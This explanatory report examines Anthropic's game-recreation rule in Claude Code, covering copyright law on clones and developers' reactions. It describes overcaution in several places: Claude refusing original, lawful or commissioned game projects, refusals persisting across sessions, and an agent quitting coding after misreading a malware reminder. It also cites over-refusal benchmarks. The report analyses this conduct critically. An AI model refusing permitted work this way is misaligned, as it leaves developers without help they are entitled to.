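Anthropic has not disclosed any separate program that checks Claude's answers against the game rule. Without one, mistaken refusals reach the developer uncorrected, as do copies of existing games that Claude fails to recognise.

Written rules have a large effect. The *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested six models with requests that clearly broke a custom rule of the kind a company might set. The share of answers that broke the rule, or came close, was 38% to 65% without the rule in the prompt and 1% to 12% with it. A standard moderation model found almost nothing unsafe in the answers, so an ordinary content filter would not have enforced these rules. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the figures cover only forbidden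 requests, so they don't show how much permitted work the models refused.

A model can also judge a project correctly but misread the instruction. In the Hacker News thread *Regression*, a user of Claude Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, said that every file Claude read came with a reminder to check for malware. According to the user, Claude would confirm that a file was harmless, then quit because it took the reminder to mean that it must not write any code. This is one user's account, although the thread's title refers to the same kind of refusal. Claude would make the same mistake with the game rule if it accepted that a game was original but declined anyway because the instruction is about games.

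### What the files do not show

Whether a recreation is legitimate often depends on a contract, which is usually in someone's email rather than among the game's source files. A developer with permission can tell Claude that the owner has agreed, but so can someone without it. Claude can't check either claim, and the published rule gives no guidance on how much weight to give them.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) reports what models do when they lack the facts that decide whether an action is allowed. In one example, a user asks an office assistant to share a folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a file that only human resources staff and managers may see, but the text the assistant reads doesn't reveal this. The test had 60 cases in which the requested action broke a hidden rule and 60 in which it was allowed. Each of the five models carried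 out the forbidden action in 54 to 59 of the first 60 cases and made mistakes in 2 to 8 of the allowed ones.

In most of those errors, the office models went ahead when they should not have, because everything they could see looked innocent. With a licensed remake, the work looks like copying and Claude can't see the license that permits it, so the same lack of information should lead to more refusals.

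In Wu and Gong's test, a checking program with access to the company's records was right in 93% of cases, compared with 69% for one that checked only the content. Game licences are mostly private agreements, so Claude has no comparable records to consult unless the developer supplies them.

### Borrowed names

Developers often describe new games by referring to existing ones. The "roguelike" genre is named after Rogue, and "Metroidvania" combines the names Metroid and Castlevania. A designer who writes "Zelda-style dungeon" in a task list probably wants locked doors and a map, not Nintendo's characters. The meaning is obvious to other developers, but the same words would also appear in the notes for an actual copy.

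Models can be bad at telling such cases apart. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, wrote nine prohibitions for a technology company and collected 225 requests, slightly more than half of them permitted. The permitted requests were deliberately close to the prohibitions in wording or meaning. For example, one prohibition barred users from asking for temporary session files, and one permitted request was to store the user's own working files temporarily.

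The most accurate of the six models, gpt-oss-120B, wrongly flagged about 46% of the permitted requests, or 24% of all requests in the set. All six were open models, most of them small, and they only had to classify requests. Opus 5.5 would probably do much better. But the test isolates the mistake that a borrowed name can lead to, which is assuming that a shared word means a shared purpose.

Cisneros-Velarde also asked the models about each prohibition separately. Wrong flags rose for five of the six models, and for gpt-oss-120B they went from 24% to 32% of all requests. Nine questions give a model nine chances to make a mistake, which could explain much of the rise. But a direct question about a prohibition may also make a model more likely to find a violation. In the Conflict Simulations case, the refusals began after the developer asked Claude to check whether the rule applied.

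### A word without a threshold

Even if Claude knew all the facts about a project, it would have to decide how much similarity makes a "recreation". A game can share another's rules, levels, artwork, name or code, in any combination. People learning to program often start by building Snake, which is both a type of game and a particular game that Nokia put on its phones. Claude could reasonably treat that exercise as a genre game and allow it, or treat it as a recreation of an existing game and refuse it.

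*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this kind of ambiguity as a central obstacle to making AI systems follow rules written in ordinary language. In legal systems, courts use established principles for reading statutes, and agencies write more detailed rules when a law is vague. The paper tries both ideas on AI models, by adding instructions on how to interpret a rule and by rewriting rules until models apply them more consistently, and reports promising early results. The two sentences on games include no guidance on interpretation. A decision in one session also sets no precedent for the next, so two developers with near-identical projects could get different answers.

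The final clause of the text Parreno quoted creates a further difficulty by extending the ban to games "renamed or called original". On a careful reading, Claude should decide from the game itself whether it is a recreation, and only then disregard the label.

Claude has been told that copiers describe their games as original. If it reads the instruction carelessly, it may discount the same statement from an honest developer, or even take it as a sign of disguise, which leaves the developer with little else to say. Renaming a project is also common in development, since many games start with a working title borrowed from whatever inspired them. The old name may remain in folders and file names long after the game has become something else.

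### When two rules meet

The game rule combines a permission with a prohibition, and some requests fall under both. A developer might ask Claude to finish her own farming game and add a fishing contest "exactly like the one in Stardew Valley". The sensible response is to work on the rest of the game and discuss the contest with her. Refusing the whole project would be a false positive, even if Claude were right to refuse the contest.

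In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested requests of this kind. They invented 30 companies with 882 rules between them and put each company's rules in a chatbot's system prompt. They then wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For five models they also tested the rules one at a time. The models got 2.4% to 4.2% of the single-rule requests wrong, but 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined ones. Where one rule permitted part of an answer and another forbade part, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a mistake 21% of the time.

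These figures count both withholding something allowed and giving away something forbidden, so they are not rates of wrongful refusal. The type of request with the highest error rate tested whether the chatbot would release information too early. The requests were also deliberately difficult. In a smaller comparison, the error rate was 32% with the researchers' method for finding awkward combinations, but 4% when a model wrote test requests from the rules without that method. However, the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the real rates may be higher. The rise in errors from single to combined rules is more useful than any one percentage, because it suggests that a model can understand each sentence of the game rule and still apply the two together badly.

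Anthropic warns users that if two of the instructions they write contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily." If Claude handles contradictions in the system prompt the same way, a developer rebuilding their own old game could get help in one session and a refusal in another.

Anthropic had recognised the general problem by July. In records of its own staff's sessions, it found conflicting instructions to Claude, one to document code as appropriate and another not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so. Anthropic also admitted that its strict rule on comments had been wrong for some requests, and replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Three months later, it used a fixed prohibition for games, the kind of instruction it had been removing.

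### How a refusal could persist

Constantin reported one commenter's hypothesis that memory or Git history made the refusals persist in the Conflict Simulations case, but nobody appears to have tested it.

The part about memory is plausible. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads two kinds of saved text at the start of each session and otherwise starts afresh. One is a file of project instructions, usually called CLAUDE.md, that the developer writes or asks Claude to draft. The other is a set of notes that Claude writes for itself. If Claude answered the developer's question by saving a note that the project recreated existing games, every later session would begin with that conclusion, and Claude might repeat it without examining the project again. Teams often share the instruction file through version control, so a mistaken line in it could affect a colleague who had never asked about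 the rule.

Git history is a weaker candidate, because Anthropic's documentation doesn't list it among the texts that carry over automatically. Claude could still find a commit message that mentioned the refusal, but only if it looked through past changes during the work.

A simpler possible explanation is that the new sessions had the same rule and files, which could have been enough for Claude to refuse a borderline project again. A developer could test the hypothesis by removing the saved notes, copying the code to a new folder without its history and making the original request without mentioning the rule. The test would need several attempts with and without the notes, since Claude might answer the same request differently each time.

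### What over-refusal studies measure

Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for a model's refusal of a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one. The method of testing for it comes from XSTest, a 2024 set that includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe XSTest questions and 962 from a newer set, OR-Bench. Another AI model classifies each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies that are refusals of either kind. Indirect refusals matter for the game rule because the "pushing back" that Osmani admitted, according to Tom's Hardware, may have included some.

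Recent models refuse very few of the older test questions. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) put 7,664 harmless and harmful questions from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions chosen because models tend to refuse them, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%. Most of the refusals and blocks therefore came from outside the model, as they probably did in the reverse-engineering complaints about Claude Code. The 6.2% is the closer comparison for the game rule, which relies on the model's own judgement. But it comes from the predecessor of Opus 5.5 and from questions selected to be difficult, so ordinary game projects should be refused less often.

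Jordan also repeated the refused questions four times in fresh conversations, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of these questions on some tries but not others, although the wording was identical. A developer Claude refuses may therefore get the work done by asking again, and a screenshot of one refusal doesn't prove that Claude always refuses that project.

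Tests like these would catch a model misapplying the game rule, but they wouldn't show that the rule is too broad. *Blind Refusal* (2026) points out that they count a refusal as wrong only when the request is safe in itself. It studies requests that do break a rule, where the rule is unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and uses "blind refusal" to mean declining without considering whether the rule deserves enforcement. The game rule isn't illegitimate, but a licensed remake raises a similar problem, because the owner's consent is a good reason not to enforce the rule. A model that never considers consent would refuse the remake and still score perfectly on XSTest.

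None of these studies tested the game rule, so the rate at which Claude Code wrongly refused game projects remains unknown.

### A hypothetical example

Even a low error rate can make a large share of refusals wrong if few people are trying to copy games. As an invented example, suppose developers bring 1,000 game projects to Claude Code, and 50 of them are unlicensed copies. Claude refuses 90% of the copies and 2% of the other projects.

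Claude correctly refuses 45 copies and misses five. It also refuses 19 of the 950 legitimate projects, so about 30% of its 64 refusals are wrong. In the dispute, Anthropic could cite the 98% of legitimate projects that Claude accepts, while developers could cite the share of refusals that are wrong.

| Hypothetical case | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
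| 50 copies, 2% of other projects refused | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 50 copies, 0.5% of other projects refused | 45 | about 5 | about 10% |
| 10 copies, 2% of other projects refused | 9 | about 20 | 69% |

Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.5% reduces the share of refusals that are wrong to about 10%, without letting through any more copies. In the third row, Claude is as accurate as in the first, and the only difference is that just 10 of the 1,000 projects are copies. More than two-thirds of the refusals are then wrong, so the real share depends heavily on how many users ask for copies.

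Even 2% is a demanding target, because it applies to whole projects and a project can take many sessions. If each project took 50 sessions, each with the same independent chance of a wrong refusal, Claude could wrongly refuse work in only about one session in 2,500 to meet the target. If it did so in one session in 200, about 22% of legitimate projects would have at least one wrong refusal.

The example also assumes that nobody has permission to make the copies. Suppose the games' owners had commissioned 10 of the 50. Claude would refuse nine of those, and the wrong refusals would rise from 19 to 28 out of 64, or 44%. Reducing the 2% to 0.5% would lower that share only to about 28%, because most of the remaining errors would come from Claude following the rule correctly.

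## Was the refused work lawful to build?

Anyone in the United States may build a game that plays like an existing one, provided they don't copy its artwork, text, music or code without permission. The game rule bars recreating a specific game whether or not the project copies any of those things, so some of the work Claude refused was probably lawful. The wargames in the Conflict Simulations complaint are harder to judge, because the answer depends on who holds the rights and what the developer copied.

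### What copyright covers in a game

US copyright law protects "original works of authorship" recorded in a lasting form. Section 102(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* lists several kinds, including literary, musical, pictorial and audiovisual works. These cover most of what a player sees, hears and reads, and program code counts as a literary work. Section 102(b) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", however an author describes or illustrates it.

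According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Games*, copyright does not protect the idea for a game, its title or the methods of playing it, although the text of the rules and the art on the board or box may be protected. A programmer can therefore turn a board game's rules into software, but can't copy the rulebook's text into the help menu. The office's 2016 leaflet, also titled *Games*, adds that once a game is public, copyright law doesn't stop others from developing another "based on similar principles".

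It is settled law that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea or system itself. The Supreme Court held in Baker v. Selden (1879) that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not extend to the system. The Copyright Alliance's *Game On! Copyrightability of Board Games* applies the same principle to board games, even though the Alliance represents copyright owners and would gain from a broader reading. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, also limits copyright to the expression of an idea or fact.

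Some expression is also free to copy because a designer could hardly avoid it. Judge Wolfson explained the two doctrines involved in *Tetris Holding, LLC et al v. Xio Interactive*. Under "merger", nobody can own the expression of an idea if there are few or no other ways to express it. Under "scènes à faire", nobody can own the stock elements of a genre, such as the clubs and sand traps that a realistic golf game needs.

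A copied game can infringe trademarks and patents as well as copyright. Its title may be a trademark, and an inventor can sometimes patent a mechanic, as Nintendo did for its puzzle game Dr. Mario. Copyright matters most here because the projects in dispute are mainly versions of existing games.

### How courts have treated clones

The Tetris case shows how a developer can copy only what they believe to be rules and still lose. In 2009, Xio Interactive released Mino, a puzzle game for the iPhone. The company admitted that it had downloaded the official Tetris app and deliberately copied the game. After researching copyright law and taking legal advice, it had concluded that it could copy anything connected with a rule or a function.

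Wolfson ruled for the owners of Tetris in 2012. She agreed that anyone could use the rules: pieces made of squares fall, the player rotates them, a full row disappears, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. But she held that the style, colours, shapes and movement of the pieces were expression. Xio's own expert had accepted that a designer could make the pieces in an almost unlimited number of ways, so Xio did not need to use the ones in Tetris. Wolfson also counted smaller details against Mino, such as the exact size of the board and the shadow that shows where a piece will land, though she wrote that these might not have been infringement on their own. IPWatchdog's *Tetris Gets Permanent Injunction Against Xio* (2013) reported the injunction that ended the case.

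The court ruled against Mino even though the game contained none of Tetris's source code. This matters to developers who use Claude Code, because Claude normally writes new code for whatever it builds. New code doesn't make a game lawful if an ordinary player can't tell its screen from the original's. The ruling also suggests that imitators were free to copy Holmér's idea of rotating the whole Tetris board, however unfair that seems. Neither they nor Holmér were free to copy the familiar Tetris pieces.

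A ruling from later in 2012 is harder to interpret. In Triple Town, by the studio Spry Fox, players match three objects to make a better one, so grass becomes a bush, then a tree, then a hut. In its rival Yeti Town, saplings become trees, then tents, then cabins, and yetis replace Triple Town's bears. According to the law professor Goldman's *Recent Ruling in Triple Town/Yeti Town Game App Dispute Provides Cautionary Lessons*, the judge rejected or weakened much of Spry Fox's claim. The judge found that awarding points and coins was standard, that the six-by-six grid was functional, and that the rules had "thin" protection at most. The judge still let the case continue, because the sequence of objects and the setting were plausibly too similar.

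In Madisonian's *Spry Fox Attacks the Clones*, the law professor Greg Lastowka saw the decision as a small step towards protecting game mechanics. He disliked clones but worried that further steps could let companies own whole genres for more than a century. The judge had ruled only that Spry Fox's claim could go forward, and the parties then settled, so no court decided whether Yeti Town infringed. The settlement gave Spry Fox ownership of Yeti Town, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Spry Fox's Triple Town triumph sees studio pick up Yeti Town IP*.

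The two judges also seem to have disagreed about board size, which Wolfson treated as expression in Tetris and the other judge treated as functional in Triple Town. If federal judges with full briefs and screenshots can differ on this, Claude will sometimes misjudge it when it has only a folder of source code.

The closest case to the wargames is about Bang!, a tabletop card game set in the Wild West. A sheriff and deputies fight outlaws and a renegade, and all but the sheriff keep their roles secret. Legends of the Three Kingdoms has nearly identical rules but is set in ancient China, where a monarch and ministers face rebels and a turncoat. Many of its characters have the same special abilities and number of lives as their counterparts in Bang!, but different names and pictures.

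Judge Rosenthal (2016), in *DaVinci Editrice S.r.l. v. Ziko Games, LLC et al*, found no infringement and dismissed the case permanently. The owner of Bang! argued that the characters and the way they interact were creative expression. Rosenthal compared a character who can attack from further away to a rook in chess, whose long reach is just part of the rules. She also compared Bang! to basketball, in which players have roles but no script. Two years earlier, on almost the same facts, the court had thought the characters' abilities might qualify for protection.

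Rosenthal accepted that a game with a fixed story and developed characters, such as one in the Legend of Zelda series, can be expressive in the way a film plot is. She therefore did not clear every clone that has new artwork. Changing the theme of a card game is safer than changing the names in a story-driven adventure.

A card game can infringe copyright even though its rules are free to copy. Loeb & Loeb's *Lucasfilm Ltd. LLC v. Ren Ventures Ltd* (2018) describes a mobile card game called Sabacc whose makers used images and dialogue from Star Wars. The court rejected their fair use defence and ruled against them on copyright.

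The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz concludes that liability for a clone often depends on whether its developer created a new visual design. This is a reasonable summary of the cases, though all of them were decided by trial courts, whose decisions other courts need not follow. The game rule differs greatly from the law. Legends of the Three Kingdoms is arguably a recreation of a specific existing game, which the rule forbids "even if it is renamed", so Claude would probably have had to refuse to build it, although a federal court found it lawful.

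### Taking a finished game apart

A developer who ports a game without the source code usually has to copy the finished program to study it. US courts have allowed this kind of copying within limits.

In the early 1990s Accolade wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers bought a console and three cartridges, converted the machine code into a form they could read, and wrote a manual on what a game needed to work with the console. Accolade then used the manual to prepare its own games, most of which it had already released on other machines. Each game was at least 500,000 bytes long, and Accolade employees said the only Sega code in it was a segment of about 25 bytes.

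In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) held that copying a program to study it can infringe copyright even if the finished product does not. But he found that Accolade's copying was fair use because the company had a legitimate reason for it and no other way to reach the unprotected parts of the code. The fair use defence depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Sega Enters. Ltd. v. Accolade, Inc* explains that the court thought banning the copying would have given Sega a monopoly in practice over functions that copyright does not cover.

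Connectix went further and repeatedly copied the PlayStation's entire built-in operating software while developing a program that let computers play PlayStation discs. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp*, Judge Canby (2000) found this fair use as well, because the finished program contained none of Sony's code. For the same reason, the court gave "very little weight" to the amount copied, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sony Computer Entm't, Inc. v. Connectix Corp*.

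Both decisions protect people who take a program apart to write a different one. Recompilation translates a game's code so that the same game runs on a new machine, and the translated code is still a version of the original. Copyright owners control copies and adaptations of their work, so someone who recompiles a game needs a stronger argument than Accolade or Connectix did.

Some projects try to avoid the problem by asking players to supply files from their own copy of the game. This keeps the artwork and music out of the download, but the download may still contain the game's code. If it includes the translated code, the project is distributing an adaptation of someone else's program, which is probably infringement. If it contains only a tool that translates the game on the player's computer, the project's legal position is much stronger and closer to Connectix's.

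The player's position is less certain. Section 117 of the copyright statute lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it where that is essential to using it on a machine. Reinhardt declined to extend this section to Accolade's disassembly. Someone who only wants to play a game they bought has a better claim to the section's protection, but publishers often argue that they license games rather than sell them, so the player may not count as an owner.

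Copy protection can make a port unlawful even when the copying would have been fair use. SOFTIC's *エミュレータ作成目的のリバース・エンジニアリングをフェアユースと判断* (2000), a Japanese commentary on the Connectix case, notes that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans supplying tools to get around copy controls. Section 1201 of the Act also forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on many console discs. Section 1201(f) allows bypassing for reverse engineering that makes programs work together, but the new program must be "independently created". An emulator or a new game might meet that condition, but a translated copy of the locked game almost certainly would not.

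Many hobbyists see their ports as preservation. Bhutia cites an estimate that about 87% of games released before 2010 are "critically endangered", meaning people are losing the ability to play them. This could support a fair use claim, since a port takes few sales from a game that nobody sells. But owners do re-release old games, and a free port could reduce what they earn.

European Union law reaches similar results without a general fair use defence. Its 2009 directive on computer programs lets a lawful user study how a program works, and allows decompilation where it is indispensable to make an independently created program work with another. Nobody may use what they learn from decompiling to write a program with substantially similar expression. In SAS Institute v. World Programming (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright in a program does not cover its functionality, so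 a competitor could imitate what the SAS software did without copying its code. A European developer may therefore also reproduce a game's mechanics, but would find a recompiled port at least as hard to defend as an American would.

### Five kinds of project

The table compares the October rule with the likely position in US law. The legal column assumes that no patent or trademark is involved.

| Project | Under the October rule | Probable position in US law |
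|---|---|---|
| Genre game with its own art and text | Allowed | Lawful |
| Close copy under a new name | Barred | Infringing if it copies the art, text or distinctive look; often lawful if it takes only the rules |
| Remake by the rights holder | Unclear, because both sentences apply | Lawful |
| Digital board game for a client who owns a copy | Barred | Programming the rules is lawful; reproducing the map, artwork or rulebook needs permission or a fair use defence |
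| Recompilation that needs the player's own game files | Probably barred, if Claude counts a port as a recreation | Unsettled; weak if the download includes translated code or someone bypasses a lock |

The rule matches the law best for genre games, though not perfectly. A platform game can be original except for a main character who looks exactly like Mario. Claude could build it under the rule, because it doesn't recreate an entire existing game, but Nintendo could still sue.

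Remakes are lawful only if the person asking is the rights holder. A developer who made the original game may not own it. They may have made it as an employee, in which case the studio normally owns the copyright, or they may have sold the rights to a publisher. The music may have been used under a licence that has since expired. Claude would still be wrong to treat every such developer as a pirate.

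Close copies are the most varied category. Mino and Legends of the Three Kingdoms each took nearly all the rules of a successful game, but only Mino infringed. The rule applies equally to both, so it is too broad if its purpose is to prevent infringement, which was the reason Osmani gave. Anthropic may still have good reasons to refuse both, since a company can decline to help with lawful clones that it finds distasteful or that might lead to a lawsuit.

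### Owning a game and owning its copyright

The GitHub dispute that Constantin reported is about the fourth row of the table. The commenter who made an exception only for work done for the rights holders is right about ownership, but wrong to treat a digital board game as just another reverse-engineered port.

Someone who buys a wargame owns the physical copy and can play, lend or sell it, but the publisher or designer usually keeps the copyright. The official notes in the U.S. Code draw the same distinction for books, describing a book as a copy that embodies a literary work rather than a "work of authorship" itself. As Reinhardt noted, section 106 of the statute gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work and to prepare new works based on it. The client never had that right, so they cannot pass it on to a programmer.

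A good part of a board wargame is not subject to copyright, so this matters less than the commenter thought. A cardboard game has no program to reverse-engineer, so a developer has to write all the code. The developer can use the rules for movement and combat and the facts of the battle. Standard military symbols are probably free to use too, since it would be hard to represent an infantry division without something like them.

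It is less clear whether copyright protects the numbers on the counters. They typically show how strongly a unit attacks and how far it moves, much like the character abilities that Rosenthal treated as rules. But a designer may have chosen hundreds of them by judgment, and courts sometimes protect an original selection or arrangement of material even when the individual items are free to copy. No case described here decides the question for wargames.

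A developer most needs permission for the map, the artwork and the rulebook. Copyright law lists maps among pictorial works, so scanning a wargame's map copies a protected work. A developer could draw a new map from historical sources, but a client who wants their own copy of the game on a screen may expect the original map, with the same terrain in every hexagon. Reproducing the designer's decisions that closely is riskier than drawing a new map of the same battlefield.

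Fair use might still cover a private digital version. The client has already paid for the game, the developer makes only a personal copy, and the publisher might not sell a digital edition that the copy could replace. But the developer charges for the work and may copy the whole map and every counter. US courts have also been wary of businesses that justify copying by their customers' private purposes. In Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services (1996), a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from a copy shop that sold course readings to students. A paid programmer who scans a client's wargame would probably face the same objection, unless the publisher had agreed to the copying.

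### Which refusals were mistakes in law

The Conflict Simulations refusals were false positives if the clients hold the rights or have a licence from the rights holder, because the whole project would then be lawful, including its use of the original map and artwork. The refusals were also false positives if the clients own only boxed copies but the developer used new artwork and rewrote the text. Refusing would be right, or at least defensible, if the developer was reproducing the published map and counters without permission. Even then, Claude could have helped program the rules, so refusing the whole project would have gone further than copyright requires.

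It is unknown which of these situations is the true one. The clients probably wanted the game to look familiar, so the answer likely depends on whether there was a licence. The developer didn't mention one, but that is weak evidence that none existed, since someone writing an angry bug report may not think to describe their contracts.

The mistakes that Osmani admitted are easier to classify, although nobody has named the projects. Any original or genre game that Claude pushed back on was probably lawful to build, unless it used someone else's artwork or characters. Refusing those lawful games also misapplied the rule.

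Copyright was no reason to block the anti-cheat code or the security review, since both developers were working on their own games. Whether the reverse-engineering work was lawful depends on what the user planned to do. Studying a program to make another one compatible with it is often lawful under Sega v. Accolade, but distributing a translated copy of a commercial game usually is not. It is rarely clear from the complaints that reached the press which of the two the user intended.

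## How did developers react, and what did Anthropic change?

Anthropic loosened the game rule about a week after introducing it, so that developers can name an existing game to explain how their own should play. Copying is still banned, and Anthropic appears to have announced nothing for people who build versions of existing games on commission. Even the developer behind the best-documented complaint wanted Claude Code to act against real infringement, so opinion was less divided than the headlines suggest.

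### The objections

Leong wrote that legitimate developers were "furious". The owner of Conflict Simulations, whose board wargame projects Claude Code had refused, was annoyed but made fairly modest requests. According to Constantin, the owner asked Anthropic to aim the rule at real copyright infringement and to give professionals a way to get verified.

The developer mainly argued that the rule fails to distinguish piracy from paid work for a game's owner. That criticism is fair, and verification would be one way to show Claude the owner's consent, which it can't see in the project files.

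Another objection was that Anthropic introduced the rule without notice and, according to Chasm, without a setting to turn it off. Even Parreno, who welcomed the rule, described the flag as letting Anthropic perform "remote system prompt injection". That phrase makes the change sound more sinister than it was, because "prompt injection" usually means an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Anthropic writes the system prompt itself and changes it often.

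The complaint about lack of notice is still a good one. A freelancer needs to know what a tool will refuse before promising a client a delivery date, and users learned of this rule from a YouTuber. The demand for a way to turn the rule off is weaker, because people who wanted to copy games would use it.

Anthropic's silence about the game rule is harder to excuse given what it did put in its changelog. On 30 October, the day Osmani confirmed the rule, Anthropic announced there that Claude's charting guidance would now have it answer requests for pie charts with bar charts. On 9 November, it added that Claude's design guidance now treats Inter and Space Grotesk as good default typefaces. The game rule may have had no entry because it was delivered by flag, but developers would surely rather hear about a ban on some of their work than about typefaces.

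The third objection was that paying professionals had no exemption. This objection is stronger when it rests on a business's reliance on the tool rather than on payment, since pirates can subscribe too. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) describes making four games with AI in a few weeks without looking at the code, and says he enjoyed playing all of them. He credited Opus 5.5 with real improvements in 3D modelling, music and, to his surprise, game design. When he told it to make one game "a LOT more fun", it did. He doesn't discuss the rule, but his experience suggests that a developer who lost Opus 5.5 for a project would find it hard to replace.

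Some critics of AI restrictions predict that users will switch to open models, which can run on people's own computers, where a company's server-side instructions don't apply. No named developer appears to have said publicly that the game rule made them switch. The prediction is plausible for people determined to copy games, and Axios reported that some of them were already using DeepSeek's models. If they leave and honest developers stay, the honest developers will get most of the mistaken refusals. That is a reason to make the rule more accurate but a weak reason to drop it, since Anthropic can reasonably decline to help copy games even if someone else's model would.

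### The case for the rule

Supporters of the rule left less of a public record, partly because developers never find out when Claude declines to copy their games, so they don't post on GitHub to thank anyone for the refusal. The number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule did more harm than good.

Parreno was the most openly approving of the journalists, writing that Anthropic had "drawn a line" and describing the ports and decompilations as illegal. Some of them probably were, but the law permits some decompilation. Parreno also wrote that Claude would now assess every instruction for illegality, including intellectual property infringement. By Parreno's own account, the Anthropic announcement behind this claim referred to cyberattacks, so Parreno seems to have extended it to copyright.

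Other coverage supports the rule mostly by describing the problem. Bhutia writes that a flood of AI-made mashups and ports is pushing the games industry "into chaos". Mangalam (2026), in *Anthropic cracks down on video game cloning with new Claude restrictions*, describes serious concerns about people reverse-engineering popular games with AI, rebuilding them for web browsers or moving them to platforms they were never released for. Mangalam adds that independent developers had started to pull material down amid these concerns, which fits Takahashi's report of companies giving up public testing.

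No independent developer whose game had been cloned appears to have commented on the rule by name, but they might benefit from it. Strangers copied Freya Holmér's rotating version of Tetris within days. Suing over a clone like that costs far more than making it did and takes months or years, even where copyright law protects what the imitator took. A refusal by the coding tool costs the original developer nothing and comes before the copy exists.

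This is the best argument for the rule, and it doesn't depend on the copying being unlawful. Many people think it is shabby to copy an unfinished game and release it first, and Anthropic is free to agree. The argument is also stronger for small developers than for the publishers whose games dominated the coverage. A solo developer may have only one good idea that year, while a large publisher has lawyers and can usually survive a free browser port of an old game.

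According to Constantin, at least one commenter on the GitHub thread also took the stricter side and objected to the wargame work unless it was for the rights holders. The case depends on whether it was, but the developer does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Where a refused developer could turn

According to Constantin, the owner of Conflict Simulations wrote that Anthropic's support bot had ruled out any exception to the policy. This is the owner's paraphrase, so the bot's exact words are unknown.

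The bot may also have confused the usage policy with the game rule. The usage policy applies to every customer, but someone who works with the owner's permission isn't infringing, so they would need an exception to the game rule, not to the policy. If so, the bot's answer was accurate about the policy but didn't help the developer.

Staff later received both of the developer's tickets, but neither their reply nor the outcome of the appeal appears to be public. Anthropic may have settled the matter privately, or it may have considered the appeal closed once it revised the rule, although the revision does little for this developer.

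Osmani offered a more personal route by inviting developers to send him refused work. An engineer on the product can recognise a bad refusal much faster than support staff can. But the offer was a line in a post on X, with no form and no promised reply. Constantin missed the post while reporting on the story, so a developer busy with a refused project could easily have missed it too.

Osmani's invitation was also limited to refusals of "something that's yours". A game built by a contractor belongs to the client, so the literal wording excluded commissioned work. He would probably have looked at such a case anyway, but a careful reader might have seen no point in sending it.

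### The revision

Osmani announced the change in a second post on X. The fullest account is *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). It dates the post to 4 November Beijing time, when it was still 3 November in California. Tom's Hardware reported the change in English on 5 November.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic adjusted the restriction on Opus 5.5 in version 2.1.317 of Claude Code. Users can now refer to an existing game when they describe gameplay and mechanics, and Claude should build an original game of the same type instead of refusing. If a user explicitly asks for a copy, Claude still declines and suggests an original game that offers a similar experience. Osmani said Anthropic would keep refining the limits, and he again invited developers to report cases where Claude had wrongly refused their own games.

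The Chinese account also reports that Osmani conceded the earlier restriction was too broad. In the sentence Tom's Hardware quoted, he wrote only that Claude Code had pushed back on projects "it should have just built". Both accounts could be accurate, since the quotation is a small part of the post, but "too broad" may be the reporter's summary. If Osmani did say it, he was accepting that the instruction was at fault and that Claude had not simply misread it.

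The old rule may not have barred the requests he had in mind. It arguably always permitted a new farming game that borrows a mechanic from Stardew Valley, as a game in a genre. But the October wording didn't cover references to existing games, so Claude had to guess whether a famous title in a request was a comparison or an instruction to recreate that game. Anthropic's revision specifies which to assume. It therefore mainly corrects misapplication of the rule, even though Anthropic described the problem as the rule being too broad.

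The October text became public only because Chasm posted it, and neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have published the new wording. It is therefore unclear whether the new text keeps the clause that extended the ban to games "renamed or called original", or whether it specifies how the rule applies to developers rebuilding games they made themselves.

Some consequences are still fairly clear. Claude should now build a match-3 game "like Candy Crush" without argument, and add a fishing contest modelled on another game's to an otherwise original farming game. If a student asks for a copy of Snake, Claude might offer an original game about a growing snake, which would work just as well for learning to program. Such an offer is less useful the more a user needs a particular game.

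Mistaken refusals caused by a project's files may be harder to fix. Both reports describe what users say to Claude, such as naming a game or asking for a copy, but not how Claude should interpret an old working title in a folder name or a note from an earlier session. A note that a project "recreates an existing game" would remain in the files after the rule changed.

Anthropic delivered the October rule from its servers, without users having to update, but 凤凰网 ties the revision to a numbered version of Claude Code. If the new text comes with that version, developers who haven't updated may still be getting refusals under the old rule.

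### How the complaints fared

Osmani's second post dealt best with the complaint that was probably the most common, and hardly at all with the one that Constantin documented.

| Complaint or concern | Status after the revision |
|---|---|
| Claude refuses original games because the user mentions an existing one | Answered, provided that Claude applies the new text as Osmani described it |
| The rule cannot tell piracy from authorised work | Unanswered |
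| Anthropic gave no notice | Partly answered: Osmani announced the revision himself, with a version number |
| Users have no choice about the rule | Unanswered: the reports of Osmani's post mention no opt-out |
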